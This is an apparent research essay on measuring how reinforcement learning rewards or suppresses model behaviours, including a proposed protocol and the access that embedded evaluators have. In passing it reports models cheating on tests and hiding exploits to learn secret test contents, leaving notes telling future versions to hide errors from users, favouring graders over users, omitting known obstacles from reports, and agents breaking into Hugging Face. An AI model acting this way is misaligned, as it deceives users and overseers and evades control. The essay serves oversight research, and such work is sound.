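The training program records the reward of every rollout, so a developer already knows how much reward the trained policy gets. Estimating how much more it could get also requires a stand-in for the best achievable policy, which takes more compute. For example, trying ten prompts on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, would take 160,000 rollouts and give only a lower bound on the missed reward. That is about as many rollouts as 208 training steps at the batch size of 768 that Khatri and colleagues used as standard.

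An evaluator who has the training records can do part of this without producing new rollouts. GRPO and similar algorithms make several attempts at each problem, so the records show which problems the model solves in, for example, at least four of 16 attempts. An outsider with only API access has neither the training tasks nor the grader. They can write similar tasks and look for a prompt that raises the score, but the shortfall they find applies only to their own tasks.

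The amount of updating is the easiest measure to estimate. The training logs contain the number of steps, the learning rates and the batch sizes. The developer can estimate the KL divergence by sampling a few thousand responses from the trained model and computing their log-probabilities under both that model and the one before RL. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have access to the earlier model. None of these figures alone gives the smallest reward gap that the run would remove. Estimating that gap requires planting a behaviour and doing extra training, and the result may not carry over to other behaviours.

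Estimating distance from convergence requires scores on the same tasks, from the same grader, at many points in the run. Khatri and colleagues made 16,000 attempts at held-out problems every 100 steps. At the standard batch size, the model produced 76,800 training rollouts over the same 100 steps, so testing added about a fifth to the number of rollouts. Comparing training recipes takes far more compute. Khatri and colleagues used up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run to do this on a model with eight billion weights, and Shen and colleagues describe sweeps over both pretraining and RL as prohibitively expensive at frontier scale. The main source of error is the estimate of the ceiling, because a run that stops early does not determine it. An outsider with API access can measure only the end of the curve.

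Measuring behaviour sensitivity requires labelling rollouts for the behaviour and comparing the rewards of those that show it with those that don't, preferably among attempts at the same task. Detecting a one-point gap can take tens of thousands of rollouts, but a run of 7,400 steps with 768 rollouts per step produces about 5.7 million. The developer can also run an experiment that induces or suppresses the behaviour, although this may change other things too. An outsider can run a limited version, for example by telling the model to be brief and scoring its answers. This gives the reward gap under the outsider's grader, which may differ from the one used in training.

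Even privileged API access reveals little about a model's training. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw chain of thought and the company's answers to a questionnaire. On its standard setup, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. METR cautions that the evaluation prompts can also affect the rate. The finished model cheats, but we would need the rewards from training to know whether cheating received higher rewards during training or whether training merely allowed it.

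### What developers have disclosed

Developers have published some figures about RL compute. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The run had 10,400 steps, so each step took about 10 GPU-hours. For closed models, they cite only relative increases in RL compute, which were more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and similar from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

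A tenfold increase in compute could mean ten times as many steps, larger batches or longer rollouts. In the calculation without noise, only more steps would reduce the smallest gap that training removes. Larger batches would make the updates less noisy, and longer rollouts might do neither. Analysts can try to estimate a closed model's total training compute from the number of chips and the length of training, but the estimate would not show how that compute was divided among steps, batch size and rollout length, or between RL and pretraining.

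Open weights make some measurements possible without the developer's help. Researchers have counted how many weights RL changed in published models, and anyone with the versions before and after RL can calculate the KL divergence between them. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights which tasks the model trained on or how the grader scored them. Shen and colleagues released their chess models with the data and code, so outsiders could measure reward gaps and repeat the training, but the largest of those models has only one billion weights.

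Meta and Reflection AI have published results on how reward rises during RL in larger models. In November 2026, according to *Sorge vor Kontrollverlust* (2026) in the German technology magazine t3n, OpenAI disclosed internal measurements of its systems' progress for the first time. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a loss of about 2.3. If the models predict the same text, the data show how much lower the loss is for each new model. To estimate slack in pretraining, we would also need to know how much further a given model's loss could have fallen.

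Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as RL progressed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users. As with the rise in evaluation awareness, we can't tell whether either behaviour earned reward unless we compare the rewards of rollouts that show it with those of rollouts that don't.

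System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, often compare one release with another. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Much can change between releases, so we can't tell from this comparison how RL affected the habit. Successive checkpoints from one run would be more useful, and outside testers have sometimes had access to early versions. OpenAI provided early checkpoints of GPT-5, and Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with versions from before its release.

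### Why a frontier run is hard to measure

A frontier model trains on many kinds of task, and their graders may use different reward scales. The effect of these differences depends on how the algorithm rescales rewards. Khatri and colleagues compared dividing rewards by the standard deviation of each group of attempts, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and not dividing. The three methods performed similarly in their experiments, but they could affect a habit very differently when reward scales differ.

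The developer has to measure the reward gap after the algorithm rescales rewards, in the units that the optimizer receives, because rescaling can change the relative sizes of gaps on different tasks. Suppose half the rollouts come from tasks with rewards of 0 or 1 and half from tasks with rewards of 0 or 10. The model succeeds about half the time on both, and a habit lowers its success rate by five percentage points, so the reward gaps are 0.05 and 0.5. If the algorithm divides by each group's standard deviation, both gaps become 0.1. If it first subtracts each group's average and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, about 3.6, the gaps become 0.014 and 0.14, and the training signal against the habit is ten times as strong on the second kind of task.

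The mix of tasks may also change during the run. If rambling lowers reward by 0.1 on long tasks and has no effect on short ones, the average gap rises from 0.01 to 0.04 as the share of long tasks grows from 10% to 40%. A prediction based on the first value would underestimate the pressure against rambling later in the run. It is safer to measure the gap for each kind of task and recalculate the average whenever the mix changes.

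If developers alternate between supervised fine-tuning and RL, a habit that RL has nearly removed can return when the next fine-tuning examples contain it. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers spread partly this way. Developers therefore need to measure the habit before and after each stage. During supervised fine-tuning, the relevant gap is in loss rather than reward.

If a grader has a flaw, the measured gap includes the reward the model gets by exploiting it. To find out how much of the gap comes from the flaw, a developer can score a sample of rollouts with both the training grader and a slower, more careful check. A behaviour that raises only the training grader's score is probably exploiting the grader.

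Labelling is another source of error, especially for rare behaviours. Suppose a habit appears in one rollout in a thousand, and an automatic labeller catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of ordinary rollouts. Only about 8% of the flagged rollouts then contain the habit. If the habit lowers reward by 0.2, the gap in average reward between flagged and unflagged rollouts will be less than 0.02.

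People cannot read millions of rollouts, so AI systems will do most of the labelling. Researchers did something similar when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A developer can check a labeller against rollouts labelled by hand, but not for a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for, and none of the measures will give that behaviour's reward gap.

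### A protocol for a developer

*Physics of RL* expresses doubt that anyone could untangle an existing run and suggests starting with small models in which researchers control the relevant quantities. The protocol proposed below applies the same idea to short branches of a larger run. It combines methods from several of the experiments above but is not an established procedure.

1. Choose the behaviours in advance and write down how to recognise each one. Test the labeller on rollouts that people have labelled.
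2. At several saved checkpoints, measure how common each behaviour is and how much reward differs between attempts at the same task with and without it. Where possible, stop some rollouts where the behaviour might begin and continue them both ways.
3. Copy a checkpoint and fine-tune the copy to show a harmless marker, such as an unusual opening phrase, in half of its rollouts. Resume RL, subtract a known amount of reward whenever the marker appears, and record how fast it disappears. Add a second marker with no effect on reward to see how much a behaviour's share drifts without a reward gap.
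4. Use the result to predict how fast the behaviour of interest should decline, given its measured gap.
5. Fine-tune another copy to show that behaviour in half of its rollouts, resume RL with the usual reward, and compare its decline with the prediction. Train a control copy on the same transcripts with the behaviour edited out.

The developer has to save the optimizer's running averages along with the weights and restore both before RL resumes. Otherwise the first steps of the branch will differ from those of the original run. Fine-tuning the model until it shows the behaviour in half of its rollouts also saves compute, because the developer would learn little from a short branch if the behaviour started at one rollout in a thousand.

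Suppose the marker lowers reward by 0.2 and its share falls from 50% to 10% in 50 steps. If its log-odds keep changing at the same rate, as with the natural gradient, its share will reach 1% after about 105 steps in total. If its removal slows down as it becomes rare, as with the ordinary gradient, its share will reach 1% after about 407 steps. One branch can therefore show both how fast the model learns and which form fits it better.

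Now suppose that rambling lowers reward by 0.02 and that rewards are otherwise equally variable. After 200 steps, the share of rollouts that ramble should have fallen from 50% to 29% at a constant rate, or to 23% with the slowdown. Labelling 2,000 rollouts would be enough to measure the actual share to within about two percentage points.

The prediction is less precise than the measurement. If the developer estimates the gap from 9,800 rollouts with rambling and 9,800 without, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.034. Even at a constant rate, the predicted share after 200 steps could be anywhere from 18% to 43%. Four times as many rollouts would halve the width of the interval for the gap. The test therefore checks predictions about large gaps much better than predictions about the small gaps that matter in arguments about scheming.

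DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 10 GPU-hours per step. At that rate, a 400-step branch for the marker and 200-step branches for rambling and its control would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, which is about 8% of the model's RL compute and 0.3% of its pretraining compute. Results vary between runs, so the developer should repeat each branch, and running each one three times would triple the compute. A newer frontier model may need more compute per step, but its RL run may also be longer, so the branches could still be a small part of the total.

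If rambling disappears much more slowly than predicted, it may be harder to suppress than the marker, or its true gap may be smaller than the estimate. If it disappears at about the predicted rate, the developer has some evidence that the measured gap predicts what training does to this habit. Even then, a habit that fine-tuning has just added may be easier to remove than one the model has had since pretraining. It would be sensible to test the protocol on several known habits before relying on it for a behaviour such as scheming.

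### What embedded evaluators could see

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would help to assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears*. If the companies kept these promises in full, outsiders could make most of the measurements that a developer can.

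Anthropic has gone further towards this than OpenAI. On 15 October, it announced that six people from METR would work in its offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) compares their access to internal tools with that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports but can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Step counts and reward gaps don't obviously fall into any of these categories, so METR might be able to publish them.

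OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces a narrower programme with four outside organisations. METR's part is the most relevant to slack during training. Mowshowitz quotes terms under which METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, with access to checkpoints, rollouts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records. METR could use these to track how the frequency of a behaviour changed during training. If the rollouts include their rewards, it could also calculate gaps within tasks.

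Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News, its access includes code, datasets, and results of RL runs with rewards and reasoning traces. Apollo can also send prompts to intermediate checkpoints. This should be enough to estimate reward gaps for behaviours that already occur, and perhaps for some that Apollo can induce by prompting. Running the protocol's branches would also require permission to continue RL. Mother Jones reports that METR would ideally have training code and the same kind of infrastructure access as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed.

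Of the other two organisations, Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models and help the company monitor its training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, reward hacking and similar problems. Transluce will have access to many transcripts from earlier training runs, but it says its access is not "employee-level". It also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

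These limits affect what the public will learn about slack. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff outside an approved list, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story. That could make it harder to find out, for example, when a grader changed in the middle of a run. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes the limits at AI companies partly to their wish to protect intellectual property. I think evaluators should ask to publish reward gaps divided by the standard deviation of reward, because these figures reveal little about how a company built its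 model.

OpenAI presents the assessments as a complement to its safety cases for frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Transluce's staff will be able to read some of OpenAI's documentation for these cases. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make. The first is that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control.

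Reward gaps would be direct evidence for or against this claim. If subversion earned less than honest work on the same tasks, training did not directly reward it. The developer would still need to know whether the gap was large enough, and the run long enough, to remove subversion that was already present. The gap cannot be estimated from rollouts that contain no subversion. Finding no cases in a million independent rollouts would show, with 95% confidence, that subversion occurs in at most about three rollouts per million, but only if the labeller would have recognised every case.

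The table shows what each group could estimate. In the middle column, the evaluator has checkpoints, rollouts and rewards but cannot start new training runs.

| Measure | Developer | Evaluator with inside access | Outsider with only the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward forgone | Lower bound on the training tasks | Lower bound from recorded attempts and new prompts | Lower bound on the outsider's own tasks |
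| Amount of updating | Exact steps and learning rates, KL, and the smallest removable gap after a planted test | KL from checkpoints, and steps and learning rates if the company shares them | No estimate |
| Distance from convergence | Recent rate of improvement, and a ceiling if the run levels off | The same, from recorded scores or new tests of checkpoints | No estimate |
| Behaviour sensitivity | Gaps within tasks, with a check against short training branches | Gaps within tasks, with a check by prompting | Gap under the outsider's own grader |
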